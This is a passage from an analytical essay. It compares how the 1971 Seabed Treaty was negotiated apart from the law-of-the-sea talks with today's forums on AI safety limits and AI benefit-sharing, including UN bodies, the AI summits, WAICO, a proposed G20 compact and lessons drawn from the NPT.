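The conference also had far more to do. The Seabed Treaty has 11 articles, while the Convention has 320 and nine annexes. More than 150 states took part, and the negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa estimated that they had "virtually hundreds" of issues to resolve (quoted in Kikugawa's 2009 thesis on the negotiation).

Procedure also made some difference. From 1975 to 1980, delegates worked from a single text that gave only one version of each article. A delegation could still object to an article, but if it pushed too hard, others might attack the articles it liked. Kikugawa considers this method much quicker than agreeing on each issue separately and then combining the results. The conference adopted it almost eight years after Malta's note, so some of the delay may have come from how delegates handled the package rather than from the package itself.

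### Was separation the reason?

The most obvious rival explanation is that the weapons treaty required the governments that mattered to give up very little. In the options paper that Smith sent to Kissinger in March 1969, officials wrote that the United States had "no present plans or programs for seabed deployment of nuclear weapons". Such weapons did not seem worth their cost, and the officials saw little incentive for the Soviet Union to deploy them either. They added that a ban would be easier to reach before any country had deployed them.

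Opponents of a treaty replied that the real issue was what the United States might need later. It led in marine engineering and had easier access to the deep oceans than the Soviet Union, so accepting a ban would mean giving up a potential advantage. This was a real drawback, but an uncertain and distant one, and the United States would keep its missile submarines and submarine-detection equipment.

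A narrow ban was also fairly easy to check. American intelligence thought it could probably detect nuclear missiles under the open ocean before a substantial number were operational. It was less confident about enclosed seas and had little hope of finding nuclear mines that needed no outside control. But it expected a government that wanted to escape the ban to withdraw from the treaty openly, perhaps after preparing in secret, rather than cheat.

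For comparison, the Geneva committee was also discussing a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests and an end to the production of nuclear material for weapons. Both subjects had the same small forum and the same two co-chairmen as the seabed talks, and neither was tied to the law of the sea.

The United States had publicly supported a comprehensive test ban for more than a decade, on condition that inspectors could visit suspicious sites, which the Soviet Union would not accept. The Pentagon also still wanted underground tests for its anti-missile warheads and for missiles carrying several warheads. The United States had also been proposing a halt to the production of nuclear material for weapons for more than ten years and had almost stopped its own. The Soviet Union was still producing the material and consistently refused. Neither proposal led to a treaty in the years when the seabed talks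 succeeded.

A small, separate forum was therefore not enough. Unlike these proposals, the seabed ban stopped no existing programme on either side, which made superpower agreement much more likely.

But the superpowers had not yet agreed when the Geneva session opened. They began with very different drafts and took over six months to produce a joint one. Their private talks as co-chairmen probably helped, as did the absence of arguments about mining. Their agreement was therefore partly a product of the negotiation, not a wholly separate cause.

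Superpower agreement achieved much less in the law of the sea. Washington and Moscow had draft articles on the twelve-mile limit and on straits by July 1968, before either had a draft weapons treaty. But states signed those rules only in 1982, as part of the package. This looks at first like good evidence that linkage caused the delay.

But the two agreements needed consent from different countries. A ban on seabed missiles could work if the few countries able to build them accepted it. A right of passage through straits would be of little use if the countries along those straits rejected it, and they wanted something in return. The 1960 conference dealt only with the territorial sea and fishing limits, and failed by one vote. In 1982 a much larger package, including a twelve-mile limit, won 130 votes. Linking the issues probably made that agreement possible, much as it does in the example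 where B dislikes the limit.

On this evidence, separating the negotiations made a quick weapons treaty possible but was not enough to produce one. The clearest benefit was that the ban did not have to wait for a mining regime. If governments had included the ban in the law of the sea package, it would probably have remained unsigned until 1982, and the United States might then have rejected it along with everything else.

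The American refusal in 1982 also shows that a bargain can become less attractive to one side over time. According to Kikugawa, Sebenius saw the "central trade" between the United States and developing countries as navigation rights in exchange for a deep-sea mining regime. By 1982 the Reagan administration placed more value on seabed minerals, partly because it worried about supplies of strategic metals. It also believed that the navigation rights were generally available without the Convention, because states already respected them in practice.

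Suppose that, in the first example in the table, A can now get 4 of its 5 points from the limit without signing anything. A would then gain only 1 more point by signing the package and would still lose 3, so it would reject a deal it would once have accepted.

Kikugawa objects that Sebenius did not explain how domestic politics changed American preferences. That is a fair criticism of the theory, but whatever the explanation, it is hard to sustain a fifteen-year negotiation through several changes of government. The Seabed Treaty, by contrast, went from first draft to signature under a single American president.

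Even this benefit may have been limited, because the superpowers could probably have removed the ban from a stalled package and signed it themselves. In 1963 they and Britain had negotiated a partial nuclear test ban among themselves, then opened it to other countries. Formal separation in 1968 and 1969 did save them from having to break up a package later.

### What happened to demilitarisation?

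The final treaty was much closer to the American draft than to the Soviet one, except on the boundary.

| | Soviet draft, March 1969 | American draft, May 1969 | Treaty, 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it prohibits | All military use | Weapons of mass destruction and fixed facilities for them | Weapons of mass destruction and facilities specifically designed for them |
| Where the ban begins | 12 miles from shore | 3 miles from shore | 12 miles from shore |
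| Submarine-detection equipment on the seabed | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Checks | All installations open to parties that offer the same access | Observation | Observation and consultation, with inspection possible |

Most delegations in the early Geneva debate wanted the broader Soviet ban. According to FAS, the United States replied that weapons of mass destruction were the urgent problem and that nobody could verify complete demilitarisation. The objection about verification was reasonable, since inspectors would have had to look for every kind of military equipment, some of it identical to civilian equipment. It also suited the United States, which had a listening system to protect.

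Even if the talks had stayed in New York instead of moving to Geneva, the United States would not have accepted the Soviet proposal, because it would have banned American detection systems. Refusing would have been more awkward in New York, and other governments might have obtained some smaller restriction there, perhaps on conventional weapons, though no such compromise seems to have been close.

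It is also unclear how much Moscow wanted complete demilitarisation. Smith considered the proposal good propaganda, and in August 1969 Moscow gave it up in exchange for a twelve-mile line and a promise of further talks.

### The promise of further talks

The promise began as a clause in the preamble of the Soviet draft of August 1969, which called for continued negotiations on ending all military activity on the seabed. Smith advised accepting some reference to the earlier Soviet position as a "face-saver", but wanted to "take the sting out" of it by placing the talks in the context of general and complete disarmament. The options paper he had sent in March had described that goal as remote, and had noted that governments generally understood, though they seldom admitted it, that only partial measures had a realistic chance.

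Roshchin presented the promise more hopefully, telling the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament in October that the draft dealt with the most important part of demilitarisation "at this stage" and that the parties would continue negotiating. The final treaty put the promise in a separate article, Article V, in which the parties undertake to negotiate in good faith on further measures to prevent an arms race on the seabed. The article does not set a deadline or specify any measure, so a party could comply by attending talks that produced no agreement.

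Parties met to review the treaty in 1977, 1983 and 1989. The first conference concluded that the treaty had been effective in its first five years of operation. The Dutch delegate was less satisfied, because Article VII required the review to take relevant technological developments into account and nobody had given the conference any information about them. He found it hard to believe that there was nothing to report.

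The second conference met from 12 to 23 September 1983, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Second review conference of the parties to the sea-bed treaty* (1983). The American, British and Soviet governments said that no new technology affected the treaty. Sweden's delegate disagreed, citing seabed oil-production systems and small remote-controlled vehicles, both of which might have military uses. The conference again found the treaty effective and asked the UN to collect information about technology from official sources. This was a modest request, because the governments with the most relevant information were the least likely to publish it.

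In 1989, nineteen years after governments approved the Seabed Treaty, the parties reaffirmed Article V. The UN General Assembly's *General and Complete Disarmament* (1989), a draft resolution sponsored by both superpowers, was still asking the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva committee's successor, to "proceed promptly" with considering further measures. It also requested a report on those discussions in 1992 and regular reports on seabed technology. The UN General Assembly's *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (1989) records that the Assembly adopted a resolution on the review without a vote that December.

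In a useful statement at the 1989 review, all the parties confirmed that they had placed no weapons of mass destruction on the seabed "outside the zone of application" of the treaty and did not intend to. The draft resolution mentions separately that they had respected the ban, so this phrase most likely refers to the exempt belt along the coasts. If so, the parties had declared the whole seabed free of such weapons. But a statement of intent is weaker than an obligation, because a government could change its mind without breaking the treaty.

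The failure of Article V also suggests that separation was not the decisive reason the original treaty was negotiated quickly. Further talks could have used the same specialised forum, with the same leading governments and no need to settle mining first. The main difference was that they would have dealt with equipment that navies wanted to keep.

The parties' good compliance record is weak evidence that the treaty stopped anyone, since neither superpower had seemed likely to put nuclear weapons on the ocean floor. The treaty may still have been useful as a precaution. The March 1969 paper said a ban would reduce the risk of miscalculation between the superpowers and might discourage less advanced countries from placing crude nuclear devices on the seabed to blackmail their neighbours.

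### Did developing countries lose leverage?

In principle, developing countries could have refused to support a weapons treaty until the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share seabed revenue. Separating the negotiations made that trade difficult. Whether it was ever possible depends on what a refusal could have stopped and how much the superpowers would have conceded to avoid a refusal.

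A refusal by developing countries could not have stopped much. The treaty needed 22 ratifications, and NATO and the Warsaw Pact together had 22 members in 1970. France would not join, but other friendly governments could easily have taken its place. Developing countries had enough votes to deny the treaty the General Assembly's approval. That would have been embarrassing, but the superpowers could still have signed it.

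They did want that approval. The March 1969 paper listed several political benefits of a seabed agreement, including more support for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries would give up nuclear weapons. Smith also wanted a success that would protect the Geneva committee from the countries it excluded. These were reasons to make concessions, and governments outside the two alliances obtained some in the amendments to the disclaimer and the verification article. But changing a few articles took little from Washington. Sharing the revenue from deep-sea mining, or accepting an international authority with power over American companies, would have been a very large concession in return for a ban on weapons it had no plans to build.

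The threat would also have been hard to believe. Most developing countries wanted nuclear weapons kept off the ocean floor, and many wanted a broader ban than they got. Blocking the treaty in the hope of future royalties would have left the seabed open to the superpowers' missiles. This is close to the example in which B also wants the limit, except that here B could not have stopped A from agreeing on the limit with someone else.

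Submarine detection might have given developing countries more to bargain with, because the United States was already using the equipment and considered it essential. If the discussion of weapons had stayed in New York, they could have demanded something in return for accepting that seabed sensors were "peaceful". But they had no way to remove sensors from the deep ocean floor, and the United States could have kept using them without permission. At most, developing countries could have made using the sensors more controversial.

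Passage through straits gave coastal states much more leverage, since they could hinder foreign navies and aircraft. Negotiating the weapons treaty separately did not remove that leverage. The American offer of August 1970 showed that the Pentagon would support major concessions in exchange for freedom of movement.

Coastal states, many of them developing countries, eventually used much of that leverage to obtain 200-mile resource zones, which were worth more to them than a small share of uncertain mining revenue. Landlocked countries had the opposite interest but no straits to bargain with. Keeping weapons in the package would have done little to change that division, so developing countries might well have used any extra leverage it gave them to get wider coastal zones.

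## Where are AI safety limits and AI benefits negotiated today?

Governments discuss artificial intelligence in many forums, most of which deal with both its dangers and its benefits. They divided the seabed, by contrast, between two committees. AI safety limits would restrict the development or use of systems that governments judge dangerous. AI benefit-sharing would give countries without leading AI developers access to the technology, or to the computing power, training and money they need to use it. By early December 2026, none of the forums described here had adopted a binding safety limit or a binding duty to share benefits.

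The table relies mainly on *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), which surveys most of these forums for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

| Forum | Who takes part | Subject | Results by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, with companies, researchers and civil society | Both | One meeting and a summary by its co-chairs |
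| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Evidence on both | A preliminary report |
| AI summits, Bletchley Park to New Delhi | Governments and companies invited by the host | Safety at first, then increasingly benefits | Declarations and voluntary company promises |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China and more than 35 other countries, mostly developing | Mainly benefits | A founding agreement |
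| Pax Silica | The United States and its partners, 24 signatories in all | Supply chains and growth | A non-binding declaration and a joint statement |
| Manchester Compact | G20 members | Mainly safety | A British proposal |

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, also discusses AI. At its June 2026 summit in Évian, leaders met the heads of several AI companies over lunch and agreed on measures to protect children online. They also talked about supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information on incidents.

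### The United Nations panel and Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue together on 26 August 2025, in a resolution called *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The Assembly's record shows that it adopted the text without a vote.

The panel's members serve three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may have the same nationality or employer. They write an annual report that must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. According to Tanner and colleagues, they made no policy recommendations in the first report because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

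The report still contained evidence that each side in the debate could use. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI systems can carry out on their own doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings, describes this as a warning that safeguards cannot keep pace. The panel also found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for all other countries.

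The panel presented these findings at the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN members could attend, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, including more than 60 ministers. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that the organisers received beforehand, governments were the only group to give top priority to capacity-building, which means helping countries develop, use and regulate AI themselves. Most other groups put safety first.

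The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, gave the two subjects separate sessions. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* lists safety and the divide between countries as two of the four themes. But their summary reflects the governments' priorities more than everyone else's. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, it identifies four areas of emerging agreement:

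- AI could do much for development if its opportunities are weighed against its risks and countries gain capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills require sustained investment and co-operation.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of these is about keeping control of the most advanced systems, although the panel had just reported on that problem. A co-chairs' summary is also not a negotiated text, so it commits no government.

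The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, may come closer to a negotiation. The resolution instructs the Dialogue's co-chairs to hold intergovernmental consultations and "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. The Assembly will consider these understandings in its review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement on digital co-operation that called for both bodies. It may then decide whether both should continue.

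### How the resolution joins safety to development

The resolution gives the Dialogue a single mandate that covers both safety and benefits. The Dialogue's overall aim is to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, and to close digital divides. The resolution then lists seven topics, including safe, secure and trustworthy AI (first), gaps in capacity (second) and human oversight (sixth). Taken literally, this wording makes discussion of dangerous systems part of an effort to promote development.

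Developing countries gained much from this wording. The second topic covers access to AI applications and high-performance computing capacity. One co-chair of each body must come from a developing country, and the panel's membership must be geographically balanced. In another paragraph, the Assembly stresses that both bodies' work will help improve capacity-building. But the resolution provides no new money. The UN Secretariat has to support the two bodies from existing resources, and the Assembly only encourages governments, companies and foundations to contribute.

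Governments that mainly wanted attention to safety got a place on the agenda and a yearly scientific report, but no description of a system too dangerous to build and no procedure for checking what developers do. This outcome suited governments opposed to international regulation, since neither body can make rules.

The negotiators completely separated one subject, military AI, from the rest. In June, the UN General Assembly's second revised draft of the *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) noted only that the Global Digital Compact itself concerned the non-military domain. By 17 July, the UN General Assembly's fourth revised draft (2025) also limited the resolution and the activities of the panel and the Dialogue to that domain, and the final text kept this wording. The Seabed Committee at least kept the right to study peaceful use in 1968, whereas the new bodies cannot take up military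 AI at all. Yet an AI system that finds weaknesses in computer networks could have both military and civilian uses.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The AI summits began with a much narrower subject, the risks of the most advanced AI. In November 2023 Britain invited 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union to Bletchley Park to discuss these risks. In their declaration, the participants warned that the most advanced systems could cause catastrophic harm. They also welcomed help for developing countries to build AI capacity, but this was a minor part of the text.

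At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep those risks below thresholds they would set themselves. This was the closest the summits came to setting a safety limit, but the promises were voluntary and came from companies, not governments.

The summits' emphasis then shifted, as their names suggest. The first was the AI Safety Summit, the third the AI Action Summit and the fourth the AI Impact Summit. The main statement in Paris in February 2025 was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. For the New Delhi summit a year later, India set up separate working groups on safe and trusted AI and on "democratising" AI resources. The summit's declaration took note of a voluntary charter for widening access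 to those resources.

Some of the New Delhi discussion carried over to the UN. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes a group of civil society organisations, companies and academics that prepared submissions to the Dialogue during and after the Indian summit. Each summit's host chooses its agenda. Britain wanted to lead on safety in 2023, and France and India later wanted to promote investment and access, so the change of emphasis does not prove that governments as a whole lost interest in safety.

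### China's organisation and America's partnerships

China has gone further than any other government in building a new institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), published by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 members after eight more countries joined. The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya, but not India or any member of the G7 or the European Union.

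The organisation's purposes cover both safety and benefits. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) speaks of developing AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". But its priorities lean heavily towards benefits. According to SESEC, they are, in order, to build capacity through training, joint research and technological co-operation, to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and to support the UN's work. RCC, a regional communications body, also lists harmonising technical standards among its main functions. Standards could serve safety, but they could also make Chinese systems easier to sell abroad.

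President Xi Jinping made a political as well as a practical case for the organisation. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be one country's "solo performance". Speakers at a Brookings discussion in July described the organisation as more an exercise in appearances than a source of clear commitments. They also said that few African countries had taken part, but ten of the first 29 signatories on SESEC's list were African.

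The organisation is not yet fully operating. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026), making China the first of what are now 38 founding members to approve it (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

The United States instead offers chosen partners help with trade and infrastructure. It launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI equipment and critical minerals. At a second summit in June 2026, it and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring growth through AI. The State Department then invited applications for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each, starting with a system to speed up shipments through Panama's ports. Tanner and colleagues describe no safety limits among Pax Silica's aims. Kazakhstan belongs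 to both groups.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and China, so an agreement between them could matter more than a statement by everyone else. Their officials held talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They agreed to this specific limit on a dangerous use of AI without discussing how to share AI's benefits, but it was a political statement, not a treaty.

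Broader co-operation has been difficult. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought that distrust between America and China was holding back work on AI governance, and that the two countries might adopt different standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. They doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the two countries co-operated on specific problems. Their examples included responding when something goes wrong with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and reporting AI risks that could spread through the financial system.

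Some thought Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously only if they saw evidence of AI that matched human abilities in every area, while others thought recent American actions and new models had already begun to change those policymakers' minds.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to bring both countries into an agreement through the G20, a group of major economies that it will chair in 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported in September that the prime minister was presenting Britain as an "honest broker". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set out the plan on 30 November. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called for urgent agreement on four "guardrails":

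1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from "bad actors".

The first three concern safety. The fourth adds beneficial use, which is different from benefit-sharing. A new medicine discovered with AI would count as a beneficial use even if poor countries could not afford it. The announcement does not mention computing power, finance or technology for countries that lack them. Britain does offer other governments the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, but this would help them only with safety.

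The guardrails are also very general. "AI does what we want" leaves open who "we" are, and the list doesn't name any system that developers must not build. Some of the missing detail may come soon, because the institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, so it will be asking other countries to accept principles it has not yet legislated. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the plan needs both the United States and China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek news report based on Politico's coverage, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies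 and a very tight timetable, which will make it difficult to win both countries' support.

India, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and the African Union have seats in the G20, but most developing countries have none of their own. Their requests are easier to find in the UN discussions.

### What countries want to share

The most detailed requests come from the Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries that makes joint statements at the UN with China. In Geneva, the Group of 77 and China (2026), represented by Uruguay, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and said the Dialogue's success would depend on whether more developing countries gained knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships.

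Computing power is the most expensive of these. A country that builds its own data centre also needs specialised chips and a reliable electricity supply. Getting time on a shared facility elsewhere costs less, but the country then depends on whoever runs it. A civil society statement reported by CADE proposes a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, which would co-ordinate a network of research centres and give people in developing countries access to computing power. In a 2025 report summarised in Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, the Secretary-General proposed a more modest goal, that every country reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", with computing power as one of its foundations.

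Model access can be cheaper because copying a finished model costs developers very little. If developers release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, others can run and adapt it without further permission. The developer cannot recall those copies, even from dangerous users. If users instead reach the model through the developer's servers, the developer can block misuse but can also cut off a whole country. Many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance about their access to American models after the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Some speakers at the Brookings discussion thought China had done more for other countries' capacity by releasing open models than through its diplomatic promises.

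Training is the least controversial request. The Group of 77 wants it to go beyond occasional courses and strengthen universities, research centres and regulators. Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026) reports that more than 20 countries, including China, have agreed to contribute to a UN-supported network for this kind of help.

The Group wants financing to become an integral part of AI governance, but it asks only for "innovative voluntary financing options". The South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) also calls for more financing of AI infrastructure. The centre, a research organisation set up by developing countries, wants governments to treat the data used to train AI as a sovereign resource. Developing countries would control how others collected their national data and "benefit equitably from its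 use".

That could mean a payment for data, which would be the closest equivalent to a seabed royalty in any of these statements. None of them includes a request for a share of AI companies' profits. Malta wanted revenue for poor countries, but today's developing countries are mainly asking for the means to build and use AI themselves, perhaps because they have no common property on which to claim a royalty.

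The richer governments raised different issues in Geneva. An adviser from the White House science office stressed adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty. This was consistent with American domestic policy. Under a June executive order, the government asks developers for early access to their most advanced models but explicitly does not require licences. The European Union emphasised independent scientific evidence and warned against a race to the bottom.

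The Group of 77 accepts many of the principles that safety advocates want, including transparency, accountability and human oversight. But it also insists on national sovereignty and opposes standards that poorer countries could not implement. At a preparatory meeting in New York on 13 May, the Group of 77 and China (2026) said that discussions of accountability and oversight "can only be meaningful if accompanied by concrete efforts" to close technological divides. They said these efforts should include technology transfer on "concessional and preferential terms", meaning at below-market prices. Developing countries won compulsory technology transfer in the 1982 Convention but lost it in 1994.

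In July the Group again asked for technology transfer, but left out the concessional terms, and said that safety principles must come with "concrete support". The Group did not threaten to block a safety agreement in either statement. It could still turn its request into a condition next spring, when the Dialogue's co-chairs consult governments on their common understandings.

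## Should AI safety limits be negotiated apart from benefit-sharing?

Some researchers would negotiate safety limits separately from benefit-sharing, and only among the few countries that build the most advanced models. Others doubt that the remaining countries would accept a limit, or help enforce one, without getting something in return. Much depends on what the limit covers. A promise not to use AI for a particular kind of attack would require most countries to give up very little, but a cap on training new models could stop them from ever building their own.

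### The case for separate talks

In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to open a government dialogue on AI. The day before they met, Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) urged them to discuss only the most extreme risks. Singer rejected any "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would ease its export controls on AI chips in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. He thought the 2024 talks had failed because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted.

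In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) would keep export controls, limits on open models, and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. Anthropic had already refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown software flaws. MacCarthy and Schonander quote an analyst who calls such access "politically radioactive" in Washington.

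They want each government to adopt safety measures for its own reasons and tell the other what it has learned, without any negotiation. Matt Sheehan, whose "parallel" approach they adopt, argues in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that such contact could make systems in both countries safer. It could also ease some of the pressure to race, because each side would know more about the other's precautions.

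Negotiating safety limits separately works for dangers that a government would want to avoid whatever its rival did. MacCarthy and Schonander cite the 2024 statement by the United States and China on human control of nuclear weapons, which neither country made conditional on the other's restraint. A cap on AI training is different because neither government would want to stop unless the other stopped too. Their argument therefore supports separate talks, but following it would not produce a separate cap on training.

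Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for safety agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development and, modestly, American development, while Washington tightens its export controls. This arrangement is attractive to the United States because it has the chips. Stevenson's argument for keeping ocean issues separate was also about American bargaining strength, but the Soviet Union wanted separate talks on seabed weapons too. China, by contrast, wanted to discuss export controls at the 2024 AI talks, and the United States cannot keep them separate from safety if China keeps raising both.

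A better argument for separation is that only a few countries lead in AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of China's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The two governments could therefore gain some time before anyone settled how to share AI's benefits with the rest of the world.

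Governments may not have long to negotiate AI safety limits. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, describes a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked Washington to support international efforts to pace the automation of AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute say that a limit becomes harder to enforce as chips spread and governments gain time to build secret facilities. A delay as long as the one over passage through straits in the law of the sea talks could make an AI limit useless.

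### The case for a bargain

A country that agrees not to train advanced models gives up a possible industry and some of its independence. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) suggests making access to AI's benefits conditional on following safety rules. The benefits could be resources for building AI (such as chips and training), access to finished systems, or a share of the money AI earns.

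Sharing benefits might also discourage racing. If a government can count on part of the gains, it has less reason to take risks to win them all. Dennis and colleagues caution that sharing the leaders' technology could have the opposite effect, because a country too far behind to compete might catch up enough to think the race worth entering.

The leaders also have a more practical reason to want many members. The MIRI Technical Governance Team explains that a company could evade the agreement by moving banned research to a country outside it. Few people have the necessary skills, so even a handful of emigrants could make a difference. Members would also have to monitor every country that stayed out, which would be hardest for small countries. The team proposes giving members computing time for approved uses and giving poorer countries technical help, with richer countries paying a share of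 the poorer ones' costs. Countries that stayed out would get no advanced chips, and members would ban imports of their AI services.

Most developing countries could not have undermined the Seabed Treaty even if they had tried, so they have somewhat more leverage over AI limits than they had over the treaty in 1970. But that leverage is very uneven. A coalition would especially need the Netherlands, where one company makes all the machines for etching the most advanced chips, and Taiwan, where another company makes most of the chips. A bargain based on leverage might reward such places first, much as the law of the sea did more for coastal states than for landlocked ones.

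Some also suspect that a limit written by the leaders in AI would protect their lead. Anton Leicht, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, expects most countries without frontier models to get all of AI's risks and few of its benefits. The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models but bar anyone from training a new one with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Several existing models were trained with more than that, so American and Chinese companies could keep selling systems larger than any a newcomer in Brazil or Nigeria was allowed to train. There may be good safety reasons for this rule, but to the newcomer it would look much like a cartel.

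*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), which reviews comparisons between nuclear and AI governance, reports similar criticism of the nuclear regime and of AI plans that rely on a "club" of advanced states. Developing countries were still asking for a larger part in writing the rules this autumn, according to *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report from the United Nations published by Dunya News.

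The moral case for sharing benefits does not depend on leverage. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, partly because where people are born is a matter of luck and each invention builds on centuries of shared knowledge. They distinguish this claim from measures to control risk. Their argument is a strong reason to share, but if anything it counts against linking benefit-sharing to safety limits. If people in a poor country are entitled to benefit, their government's refusal to sign a safety agreement is a weak reason to exclude them.

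Dennis and colleagues warn that leading states could also use conditional sharing to pressure weaker ones into policies they don't want, or could withdraw the benefits after other countries had come to depend on them.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised

The best-known bargain of this kind, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, came from the same Geneva committee as the Seabed Treaty. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons and the others promised not to acquire any. Article IV gave every party that kept this promise a right to peaceful nuclear energy. Parties able to help others develop it were to do so, with particular regard for developing countries. Article VI committed all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament.

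Governments had expected many more countries to build nuclear weapons than did. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft paper on technology races, gives the exchange of civilian technology for restraint as one apparent reason. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which includes this bargain, now has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons, and North Korea joined, withdrew and built them. It is hard to say how much the bargain contributed to other countries' restraint, because many governments also wanted to be sure that their neighbours would not get the bomb, and some relied on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection.

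The promise to share technology was only partly kept. Article IV does not specify how much help is due or oblige any supplier to sell a particular item. Sharing could also be dangerous. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Supplier countries then tightened their controls on equipment for making such material. Iran has since cited Article IV to defend enriching uranium, which can fuel a power station or, at higher levels of enrichment, a bomb.

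Article VI has disappointed more countries. The American and Soviet arsenals shrank a great deal from the late 1980s, mostly through separate agreements between the two governments, but none of the five has disarmed. Like the Seabed Treaty's promise of further talks, Article VI has no deadline, so a nuclear-armed state can say it is still trying.

Parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review it about every five years. In May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) attributes the failure to differences over disarmament, while Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes it mainly to the conflict over Iran. The United States had insisted on references to Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Arms Control Association's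 *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). The conference president then asked for at least a procedural agreement on strengthening the reviews, but Russia, China and Iran blocked it.

The NPT remains in force without a final document. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) found that governments still voice strong support for the treaty but have been weak in following through. Linkage seems to have helped persuade countries to join, but it did not make the nuclear-armed states keep their commitments. Countries without the bomb gave up the option of building one when they joined, while the nuclear-armed states could decide later how much to deliver. A government considering a similar bargain on AI would have good reason to ask for commitments to specific amounts and dates.

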